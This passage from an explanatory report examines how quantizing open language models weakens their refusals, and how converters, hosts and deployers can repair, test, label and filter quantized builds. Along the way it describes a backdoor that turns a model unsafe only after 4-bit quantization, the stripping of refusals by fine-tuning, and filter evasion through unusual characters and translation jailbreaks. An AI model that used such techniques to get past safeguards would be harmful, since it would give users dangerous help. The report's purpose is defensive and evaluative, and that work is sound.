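Here θ stands for the current weights. If the loss is 0.50 on one side and 0.46 on the other, the software moves the weights toward the second side. Repeating this favours weights for which nearby settings also produce refusals, which should give each refusal a wider margin.

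The method is slow on its own, so Liu and colleagues first gave 100 steps of ordinary safety training to Llama 3 8B. They then disturbed each layer separately, with random noise and with quantization, and applied zeroth-order training only to the layers where this damaged safety most. The table shows compliance rates on harmful requests from HarmBench, as judged by the model Llama Guard 3.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Full precision | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
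|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.3% | 18.3% | 37.0% |
| After ordinary safety training | 5.7% | 8.3% | 25.0% |
| After zeroth-order training as well | 5.7% | 7.3% | 17.7% |

When only the weights were quantized to 4 bits, ordinary safety training produced 10 points of the 11-point improvement, or all of it by a second judge's count. The zeroth-order stage helped more when the activations were also quantized to 4 bits, contributing 7.3 of the 19.3 points. A developer who expects people to quantize only the weights might get most of the benefit by adding a little ordinary safety training.

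Targeting particular layers didn't always help. When only the weights were quantized to four bits, zeroth-order training of the whole model gave lower compliance rates than the targeted version on all three of the paper's safety measures. The targeted version did better when the activations were also quantized to four bits.

The extra zeroth-order stage added two and a half minutes to 19 minutes of ordinary training and used a third as much memory. The model's average score on general tasks fell from 67.8% to 66.5% during ordinary training and didn't fall further during the extra stage. The main safety measures count only replies to harmful requests, so they can't detect a rise in over-refusal, an obvious risk of further safety training. Liu and colleagues tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and protected them against noise and rounding, not against someone trying to remove their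 refusals.

### Official low-precision builds

Developers can also make the most popular quantized builds themselves, test them and publish the ones that pass. OpenAI's safety results for gpt-oss already cover a mostly 4-bit model. A developer with a 16-bit model could get some of the same benefit by testing and releasing its own Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ files. SentinelLABS and Censys found Q4_K_M on almost half of the open Ollama machines they surveyed, so testing a few formats would cover many users.

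Official builds would also give converters a baseline for their own work. But official builds wouldn't stop anyone from making smaller versions, as converters did with Kimi K3, and developers have some incentive to report flattering results.

Developers need to test open models before release because they can't recall a bad one. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. It couldn't do the same for downloaded copies of its open model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face by the time of the 16-problem survey.

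### Protecting refusals during conversion

Most conversion methods are designed to keep the quantized model's output close to the original's, and they treat all errors alike. Wee and colleagues pay special attention to the words whose probabilities changed most between the base model and the chat model, because refusal training should have contributed to those changes.

Their method multiplies the weights W by a matrix T, and the signals X that enter the layer by the inverse of T. Before rounding, this has no effect on the result:

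WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

After rounding it does matter, since some choices of T give numbers that are easier to store in four bits. The software adjusts T using 128 passages of ordinary text, without any harmful requests, to make this *contrastive alignment loss* as low as possible:

loss = D(chat, quantized) − 0.75 × D(base, quantized)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' probabilities for the next token differ. The first term covers the 500 tokens with the highest probability under the chat model, and pulls the quantized model toward the chat model. The second covers the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat and base models, and pushes the quantized model away from the base model.

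For example, suppose a reply to a harmful request can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 90%, and the base model gives it 20%.

| Quantized model's probability of "Sorry" | Difference from chat model | Difference from base model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.53 | −0.28 |
| 90% | 0.00 | 1.36 | −1.02 |
| 97% | 0.05 | 2.31 | −1.68 |

The loss is lowest when the quantized model says "Sorry" more often than the original did. According to the paper's appendix, a simpler version of the loss is lowest when the quantized model matches the chat model exactly, but in this example the simpler version is also lowest at 97%. In practice, T can alter the model only through its effect on rounding, so the overshoot may be small. A converter who uses the method should still check for over-refusal.

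Wee and colleagues quantized weights and activations to four bits and mainly reported accuracy on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The best competing method in each case was OSTQuant, which they built on.

| Model | Full precision | OSTQuant | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

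The new loss function reversed about half of the decline OSTQuant had caused on Llama 3.1, three-quarters on Llama 2 and a tenth on Qwen2. The Llama 3.1 result is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same test to compare several settings on that model and highlighted the best. Nearby settings often scored a point or two lower, so the 0.3-point gain on Qwen2 could easily be chance.

Identifying the safe answer is also different from refusing, as Al Hakim and colleagues' tests of a GPTQ build of Llama 3.1 showed. Wee and colleagues do report that their Qwen2 build resisted jailbreaks better than rival builds, but they report this for only one model. Their method takes 26 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, and it needs the base model, which some developers don't publish.

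Businesses often fine-tune a chat model for their own task before quantizing it, and this can weaken refusals even when the training data looks harmless. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the quantization step to restore the refusals.

They begin with the original chat model and record its internal signals for harmless and harmful prompts. In each layer, a simple classifier learns to separate the two groups by giving every prompt a score, which is positive on the harmful side. The software then quantizes the fine-tuned model and adjusts how it scales and clips the numbers. For harmless prompts, it keeps each layer's output close to what it was before quantization. For harmful ones, it tries to reduce

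loss = log(1 + e^(−score))

A harmful prompt with a score of −3, which the fine-tuned model represents much like a harmless one, adds 3.05 to the loss. A score of 0 adds 0.69, and a score of +3 adds only 0.05. The software therefore adjusts the model most for harmful prompts that the model no longer distinguishes from harmless ones.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on instructions that included different shares of harmful examples. These are the resulting compliance rates on AdvBench requests, with PTST, the rival method that did best on average:

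| Harmful examples in the data | Fine-tuned model | PTST | Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 40.4% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 44.2% | 15.0% | 8.7% |
| 20% | 51.0% | 19.6% | 11.0% |

Average accuracy on a general knowledge test was 47.2% with Q-realign and 47.9% without it. The repair took less than 40 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

These are large improvements, but they concern refusals that fine-tuning had removed. The Q-realign builds were 8-bit, and rounding to eight bits usually does little harm, so the table doesn't show whether the method would preserve refusals that 4-bit rounding might remove. The other models in the comparison weren't quantized. A plain 8-bit build of each fine-tuned model would have shown how much the extra objective contributed.

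Converters now have two promising methods and the Q-resafe repair, but nobody has shown that any of them reliably preserves refusals across models and formats. It is more practical for most converters to pick a format that has done well in audits and then test the build.

### Publishing refusal results

A converter who tests a build can put the results on the build's page. A useful entry would give the refusal rates of the original model and the build on the same prompts, the over-refusal rate, the settings and the judge.

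The test must use the quantized file. Wee and colleagues cite work by Dong and others on an attack in which a model behaves safely at full precision but becomes unsafe after 4-bit quantization. An honest converter could unknowingly make such a model unsafe, and testing only the original would miss the problem.

Results can also get separated from the file they describe. A converter can prevent some confusion by publishing the file's cryptographic hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents. If someone copies the build to another site under a new name, the hash stays the same, so a user who checks it can still find the results. Any further conversion changes the hash, so the user can tell that the old results no longer apply.

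### Why deliberate removal still works

None of these conversion methods affects someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards, because they can start from the developer's original weights. More robust refusal training might slow them down. But the 16-problem survey concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them too much work for most people. Filters that a developer supplies alongside the weights are even easier to defeat, since the user can choose not to run them.

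The safety restrictions in current open models seem fairly easy to remove. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one of Anthropic's tests after the company's researchers removed its safety restrictions. Some protective methods could even help an attacker. For example, swapping the harmless and harmful labels in Q-realign would presumably train the quantized model to treat harmful requests as harmless.

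Filtered training data is harder to get around because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge and needs enough expertise to find good material. According to the survey, however, it is unclear whether models can work out dangerous facts from harmless text, or whether larger models need stricter filters.

Two of the survey's other proposals could help with accidental losses. A developer could release a model in stages, first through its own service and later as weights, and test common builds in between. Better ways of tracing a model's origin would let hosts link a renamed 4-bit copy to the model it came from. Both remain open research problems, particularly tracing a copy that somebody has altered to avoid detection.

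### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face forbids content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access to them or generate malicious code, according to the copy of its policy in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The company can remove files or suspend accounts. It can also take the milder step of making a file less prominent, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content*.

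A quantized build that accidentally lost refusals doesn't obviously break these rules, since nobody designed it for an attack. Many deliberately stripped models arguably don't either. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular removal tool, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals just turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip models themselves, but thinks offering stripped models to everyone creates a further risk.

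Enforcement has been inconsistent. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same account still offered other stripped models, including another GLM-5.3 that its maker said refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts openly marketed models for cyberattacks, including a 4-bit build whose makers said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

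The company's record with sexual deepfakes is similar. After press investigations in 2025, it removed some of the tools reporters had found, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that many others were still available in June 2026. Hugging Face could supervise the demonstrations that run on its own servers much more closely than the files people download. But an audit by the non-profit AI Forensics found that only 3% of the demonstrations it examined moderated their output, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

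Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that when a user reports a model, the report opens a public discussion. This would work quite well for a build with damaged refusals, because other users could read the warning while the converter investigated. It is less suitable for a dangerous model, because the report may also advertise it.

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised to keep the site open to the whole industry, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, so it gains when more people use them and has a commercial reason to avoid strict moderation. It also publishes quantized builds, and could easily set a standard for other converters by adding refusal results to its own model pages.

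### Labels, gates, removal and defaults

Hosts can discourage the use of a weak build in several ways.

| Measure | Cost to researchers | How people can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Label showing refusal results | Almost none | Ignore it, or share the file without it |
| Gated download, with an account and conditions to accept | Some delay and loss of privacy | Download the file once and share it without the gate |
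| Removal | Loss of a file they may need | Upload it somewhere else |
| Safer build as the default | None, if the others stay available | Choose another build |

Removal is the measure that most clearly hinders research. Kharinaev and colleagues needed a stripped model to show how small the losses from quantization were by comparison, and Kaya used one to write the openings for the forced-start test. A badly damaged build also helps anyone trying to find out what went wrong with it.

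Removal may achieve little. When the image-model site Civitai decided to ban models of real people in 2025, its users organised to save the models and copied them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Some people now make copies before any ban. A December 2026 post on PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum, describes a members-only archive that held 33 open models, 23 of them stripped, and rewarded members for preserving rare files. The originals of all the models were still available on Hugging Face.

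Even so, taking a file off the best-known site makes it harder to find, and some people won't look elsewhere. Removal makes most sense for models whose makers advertise them for crime, because few researchers need those files. But makers can easily evade a rule based on advertising by deleting "offensive" from the name and uploading the same weights again, unless the host also checks the file's hash or tests what the model does. GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* applies a broader test to tools for making deepfakes and extremist propaganda, based on how a project is configured as well as how its makers market it.

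A gate is a weak barrier for similar reasons. One of the stripped GLM-5.3 models already had one, and users only had to accept some conditions to get access. Gates work better as warnings. A page that makes people confirm they have read "this build's refusals are untested" might stop a careless deployer, though it would not deter a criminal.

Labels depend on converters' cooperation. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people who make and share image models. Community norms influenced the interviewees' sense of responsibility more than formal policies did. The interviewees lacked clear ways to verify that a model was safe, and they used tools for crediting sources partly to build their own reputations. Converters of language models may have similar motives. If so, a visible mark for builds with published refusal results could persuade more converters to publish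 them than a rule would, because the mark would help them compete for users.

The default build matters most for people who don't compare files. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests to various builds of a model, and all of those builds refuse 10 points less often than the original. The builds answer 100 requests that the original would have refused. Now suppose a host, or a program such as Ollama, makes a better build the default, one that has lost only 1 point, and that 70% of the requests go to it. The number of extra answers falls to

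700 × 0.01 + 300 × 0.10 = 37

These numbers are invented, but they show why changing the default can help without restricting anyone's choice. The host needs to know which build refuses best, but it can't test every file, so it could start with the most downloaded models and retest when a converter replaces a file.

### Licences

A licence can forbid harmful uses or require people who share a modified copy to keep the same terms. But many open models have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which doesn't restrict what people use the model for. Restrictions can also disappear as people copy a model. For example, the archive in the PyTorchKR post listed four quantized builds under Apache 2.0, although their original pages said that the base model's licence applied.

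Four builds in one small archive can't show how often this happens. It would mostly affect law-abiding users, who might unknowingly break the real terms or miss a warning in the licence. A licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime, whether or not the copy includes it.

Developers could use licences to require converters to publish refusal results or state that they haven't tested refusals. Careful companies would probably comply, but a developer would have to find and pursue everyone who didn't. Hugging Face accepts takedown notices about intellectual property. If the uploader files a valid objection, the complainant has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Few developers would go to court over a hobbyist's missing test results, and courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights.

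## What should a deployer test and add before using a quantized model?

A deployer should compare the exact build it will deploy with the full-precision original, using the same prompts and the product's own settings. About 470 harmful prompts are usually enough to detect a 5-point change in how often the model complies. For a small model, the computing costs a few dollars, and most of the work is checking labels by hand. If the build fails this comparison, the simplest remedy is to use more bits. A public product probably needs filters even if the build passes, because the original model will also sometimes comply with harmful prompts.

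### Recording the build

The deployer should start by recording exactly which file they are testing. Kaya lists the version of the conversion software, the calibration text, whether the GGUF files used an importance matrix, and part of a cryptographic hash of each original model's weights. Someone who downloads a stranger's build may not be able to find out all of this, but they can record:

- the original model and its version
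- the converter's name and the date of the download
- the format, method and bits per weight
- the file's hash
- the program that runs the file, with its version and settings

Even minor processing can change some of a model's answers. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes small models that choose between listed options. The 8-bit versions made the same choice as the originals in about 99% of 307,900 decisions, but roughly a thousand answers went from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right. Merging a fine-tuned adapter, a small set of added weights, into the main model changed about half a percent of choices even before quantization. A firm that fine-tunes a model should therefore test the final merged and quantized file.

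The serving program's settings also matter. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* includes a test with vLLM, a program for serving models to many users. Storing the KV cache in one 8-bit format made Qwen2.5 7B comply with 30.3% of the requests it had refused. A more precise 8-bit format reduced this to 7.1%. The weights were the same, so a test of the model file with the default cache would have missed the problem.

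### Choosing prompts and settings

The deployer needs three sets of prompts: plainly harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests, including some that look harmful. The third set measures over-refusal. Public collections such as AdvBench, WildJailbreak and XSTest cover all three, but the deployer should add requests that their users might make. For example, a companion app needs many more prompts about self-harm than an invoice search tool does.

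Both versions must get the same system prompt (the product's standing instructions) in the same template. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, found that changing the template moved scores on a general knowledge test by 2 to 10 points, while rounding to four bits moved scores by at most 3.2 points on any of their tests. They tried each template on only 50 questions, so these ranges are rough, but a careless change of template could easily look like an effect of quantization. A template's text can also change without anyone editing it. Llama's inserts the current date, so Kaya fixed the date for every run.

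The test should cover every language the product supports. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that a version of Llama 3 8B gave 9 unsafe replies to about 315 English prompts and 129 to the same prompts in Swahili.

Testing should also use the product's sampling settings. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. When they collected one reply to each, a judge model found no harmful answers. They then collected 100 replies to each request at Ollama's default temperature, and the judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. One of the researchers read the replies and put the figure at about 42%.

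If a product uses random sampling, the deployer can collect, say, five replies to each prompt from each version and count the prompt as a failure if any reply complies. Both versions must get the same number of attempts.

### Comparing the replies in pairs

Each prompt now has a label for the original and a label for the build. Prompts on which the two agree don't help to show which version complies more often. The McNemar test therefore uses only the prompts on which they differ. Let b be the number on which only the build complied, and c the number on which only the original did. If quantization has no overall effect, each of these prompts is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper about a Yiddish language model, explains the exact calculation, which amounts to:

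p = 2 × the chance of getting the smaller count or fewer in b + c fair coin tosses

The result can't exceed 1. A small p means that chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split. Here are three invented results from 470 harmful prompts, for a deployer who will accept a rise in compliance of up to 5 points:

| Only the build complied | Only the original complied | Change in compliance | 90% interval | p | Conclusion |
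|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35 | 0.0 | −2.9 to +2.9 | 1.00 | Passes |
| 42 | 28 | +3.0 | +0.1 to +5.9 | 0.12 | Unclear, so test more prompts |
| 47 | 24 | +4.9 | +2.0 to +7.8 | 0.009 | Complies more, possibly by too much |

A p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05 isn't enough to pass a build. In the second row, the change isn't significant, but the interval still includes rises of more than 5 points. To pass, the whole interval should be below the deployer's limit.

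Testing an 8-bit build of the same model provides a check on noise, since 8-bit rounding changed some labels in Kaya's tests but barely moved the overall rates. If the 8-bit build's compliance rate moves as much as the 4-bit build's, the deployer should look for a mistake, such as a different template, before blaming 4-bit rounding. A deployer whose hardware can't run the original can rent a larger machine for a few hours. This is better than using the 8-bit build as the reference, which would hide anything lost between 16 and 8 bits.

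### How many prompts are enough?

The number depends on the smallest change the deployer wants to detect and on how often the two versions' labels differ. Zhuang and colleagues adapt a standard formula:

prompts needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of labels that differ ÷ (smallest change)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size. If 15% of labels differ and the deployer wants to find a 5-point change:

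2.8² × 0.15 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 470

| Share of labels that differ | To find 3 points | To find 5 points | To find 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 871 | 314 | 78 |
| 15% | 1,307 | 470 | 118 |
| 20% | 1,742 | 627 | 157 |

Fifteen percent is a reasonable first guess for the share of labels that differ, because 4-bit rounding changed 8% to 18.5% of labels in Kaya's main test. If the real share is higher, the test is less sensitive than planned. For example, if 94 of the 470 labels (20%) differ, Zhuang and colleagues would use the upper end of the uncertainty range for that share, about 24%. The test could then reliably detect only changes of 6.3 points or more.

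They also recommend writing down the plan before the test and keeping the label for every prompt. They hadn't kept their own labels, so they couldn't run a paired test on their results.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that a paired test, which compares two models on the same prompts, typically needed less than half as many prompts as an unpaired one. But some common calculators are built for unpaired tests, and one shortcut for converting their results gives about half the correct number. In one of Kotawala's examples, it gives 515 prompts instead of 1,028.

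Computing costs are low for small models. Running three sets of 470 prompts through the original, the 8-bit build and the 4-bit build produces 4,230 replies. At the average speed Kadadekar reports for models of up to about 7 billion parameters, this takes around three hours and costs a little over $2 at Kadadekar's rental rate of $0.77 an hour. Kadadekar also paid about $25 for Claude to label 11,470 replies, so labelling 4,230 would cost about $9. Larger models, longer replies and repeated sampling would cost more.

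### Checking the judge

A judge model can sort thousands of replies, but a person needs to check a sample. Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a keyword search and 2.7% according to a judge model. They read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping anyone do harm.

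Judge models also disagree with each other. In *MultiBreak* (2026), Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe, while GPT-4.1-mini raised fewer false alarms but matched human labels less often on some models. Two newer judges gave success rates about 30 points apart for the same two models. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that the disagreements vary with the kind of harm and the language, so a deployer can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a constant.

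To copy Kaya's method, the deployer reads every pair of replies that the judge labelled differently and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which build produced which reply. The sample should be larger than Kaya's. The remaining pairs fall into two groups: those where the judge labelled both replies harmful and those where it labelled neither harmful. With 70 differing pairs, the deployer might add 25 pairs from the smaller group and 100 from the larger. Reading the resulting 390 replies would take a little over three hours at 30 seconds each.

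The deployer should also let replies finish. In Kaya's test, the judge and the human labels disagreed on 27.9% of replies that hit the length limit and 12.9% of those that ended before it. Reading replies can reveal other faults. One 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B sometimes failed to stop and invented the user's next message in 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts.

### Why quality scores aren't enough

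A deployer can't rely on an existing quality test to determine whether a model's refusals have survived quantization. Kadadekar paired measures of quality with measures of safety, making 36 pairs. In every pair, the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

A perplexity test can fail to reveal a loss of refusals, as it did for Mistral 7B with a compressed cache. It can also suggest a large loss when the loss is small. With a 3-bit cache, Llama 3.1's perplexity rose to 31.0, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals. A deployer who relied on perplexity might have rejected that set-up in the mistaken belief that it had removed many refusals.

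Monitoring speed won't reveal a drop in refusals either. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* describes a set-up in which Qwen checked text drafted by another model. A 4-bit cache cut the refusal rate from 63.2% to zero, while the speed and the share of accepted drafts stayed within their usual range.

### A quick screen for many builds

Someone choosing among dozens of builds may want to know which to test first. Kadadekar designed the Refusal Template Stability Index for this. It measures how far a build's refusals have moved away from the original's stock phrases, using changes in four features of the refusals:

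- the share that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread across those openings
- their average length

The software scales the size of each change to between 0 and 1 and adds up the results, giving more weight to features that tracked the loss of refusals more closely in Kadadekar's data. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and 0.40 or more means high risk. The GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, which lost more refusals than any other in the audit, scored 0.43. Its refusals were about 68 tokens longer on average than the original model's.

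With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged all 10 builds that had lost many refusals while keeping most of their quality, and put 23 of the 45 builds in the low-risk group. But Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoffs using the same builds. Leaving out one build at a time and recalculating the weights gave the same result, although this didn't test the choice of features or cutoffs. With only 10 risky builds, the true detection rate could be as low as 72% even for similar models.

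The index also adds little to simpler measures. Counting different openings was enough to detect nine of the 10 risky builds. The change in refusal rate detected eight, which is puzzling because Kadadekar defined a risky build partly by a fall in refusals.

A more serious weakness is that the index works only if the model sometimes refuses. When Kadadekar tried it on published replies from another model that had refused none of 100 jailbreak prompts, the score was 0.0, or low risk, though the software flagged the missing data. Anyone using the index should therefore check the number of refusals too. Kadadekar says to recalibrate it for models of 13 billion parameters or more, long conversations, other languages and other judges. Since the index needs replies to harmful prompts anyway, a deployer with only one or two builds might as well skip it and run the full test.

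### What to do with a build that fails

The easiest remedy is usually an 8-bit build, which Kaya recommends wherever memory allows. If it won't fit, the deployer can try a different 4-bit method, such as Q4_K_M, or move up slightly to Q5_K_M. Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as the lowest GGUF level at which to begin a review, but does not pass it automatically.

The deployer could also use one of the repair methods for quantized weights, or ask the converter to. If the cache is causing the lost refusals, the weights don't need repair. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* describes a procedure that tests each layer's cache separately on at least 50 prompts to find which layers cause the lost refusals. It then keeps the worst layers at 16 bits or gives small groups of values their own scale factors. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on a graphics processor. It recovered up to 97% of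 the lost refusals and added less than 1% delay.

Every replacement build needs the same test. If a deployer tests five builds that are no worse than the original, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. Choosing the best of several builds creates the opposite problem, because that build may have scored well on those prompts by chance. The deployer can reduce this risk by saving some unused prompts for a final test of the chosen build.

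### Input and output filters

A filter checks the user's request before it reaches the model, the model's reply before it reaches the user, or both. It is often a second language model trained to recognise harmful text. According to *Reflex-Guard* (2026), such models typically catch 93% to 95% of harmful prompts.

Suppose a product receives 1,000 harmful requests. The original model would comply with 100 and the quantized build complies with 200. If a filter catches 94% of the harmful exchanges that get past the model's own refusals, these are the numbers of harmful answers that reach users:

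| | No filter | Filter catches 94% | Filter catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 6 | 50 |
| Quantized build | 200 | 12 | 100 |

In this example, a good filter prevents more harm than restoring the lost refusals would. A disguise that gets past the model may also get past the filter, which is why the table includes the last column. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites attacks that evaded some commercial filters up to 100% of the time by inserting unusual characters into the text. An output filter helps against such attacks because the reply may be plainly harmful even if the request was not.

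Filters also block legitimate users. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) tested models on 238 legitimate questions that contained alarming words, such as whether posting radical slogans on a foreign website is a crime. Two models not tuned for the task wrongly flagged 35.7% and 90.3% of them. Even a low false-alarm rate matters, because most products receive far more harmless requests than harmful ones. The deployer should run the harmless prompts through the complete product, with its filters on.

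The costs vary widely:

| Type of filter | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Various guard models | 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn | *Safety Beyond the Interface* |
| Second large guard model | Up to 2.7 times the cost of serving the model alone | *PGuard* |
| Detector built into the model | 3.6% more for text | *PGuard* |
| Model that answers only "allow" or "block" | Usually 19 to 25 milliseconds, and under 62 for nine calls in ten | *Persona Guardrail* |

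*PGuard* (2026) reports that its built-in detector was slightly more accurate than a separate guard model, scoring 0.848 against 0.840 on a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) is fast partly because it reuses its processing of a long set of instructions shared by every request. Each filter's own developers produced these results. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) recommends Llama Guard or OpenAI's API for routine use, and the slower reasoning model o3 where accuracy matters more than cost.

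Open models have an advantage here because a deployer can read their internal signals. *Safety Beyond the Interface* trains small classifiers, called probes, to recognise harmful content from those signals. An attacker who sees only the product's replies can't observe what the probe detects. Quantization changes the signals, so a deployer should test a probe on the quantized model it will monitor. A deployer who quantizes a separate guard model to save money should test that quantized version too.

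### An internal tool and a public chatbot

The right amount of testing depends mostly on who can send requests, how many they send and what the product can do. If each harmful attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 2% over 20 attempts on an internal tool and 99% over 5,000 attempts on a public chatbot. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from refusals and some requests are harder to refuse than others. Even so, a very low failure rate can produce regular failures in a popular product.

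The table suggests a reasonable minimum for two text-only products.

| | Tool for 50 employees | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the build | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts in each set | About 120, enough to find a 10-point change | At least 470, enough to find a 5-point change |
| Disguised requests | A small sample | A full set, with repeated replies |
| Languages | Those the staff use | All that the product supports |
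| Human checks | Pairs the judge labels differently | Those pairs and a random sample of the rest |
| Filters | Usually optional | On requests and replies |
| Other safeguards | Staff accounts and logs | Limits on repeated attempts, a way to report bad answers |
| When to test again | After a new file or major software update | After any change to the file, software, cache, system prompt or sampling |

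An internal tool needs more care if it can run code, send messages or read outside emails, because a stranger's text can then reach the model. It also needs more care if the staff using it answer calls from people in crisis. A small firm that can't afford the tests in the right-hand column can use an 8-bit build with a ready-made filter and run the shorter test. This is less thorough, but much better than relying on the original model's results.
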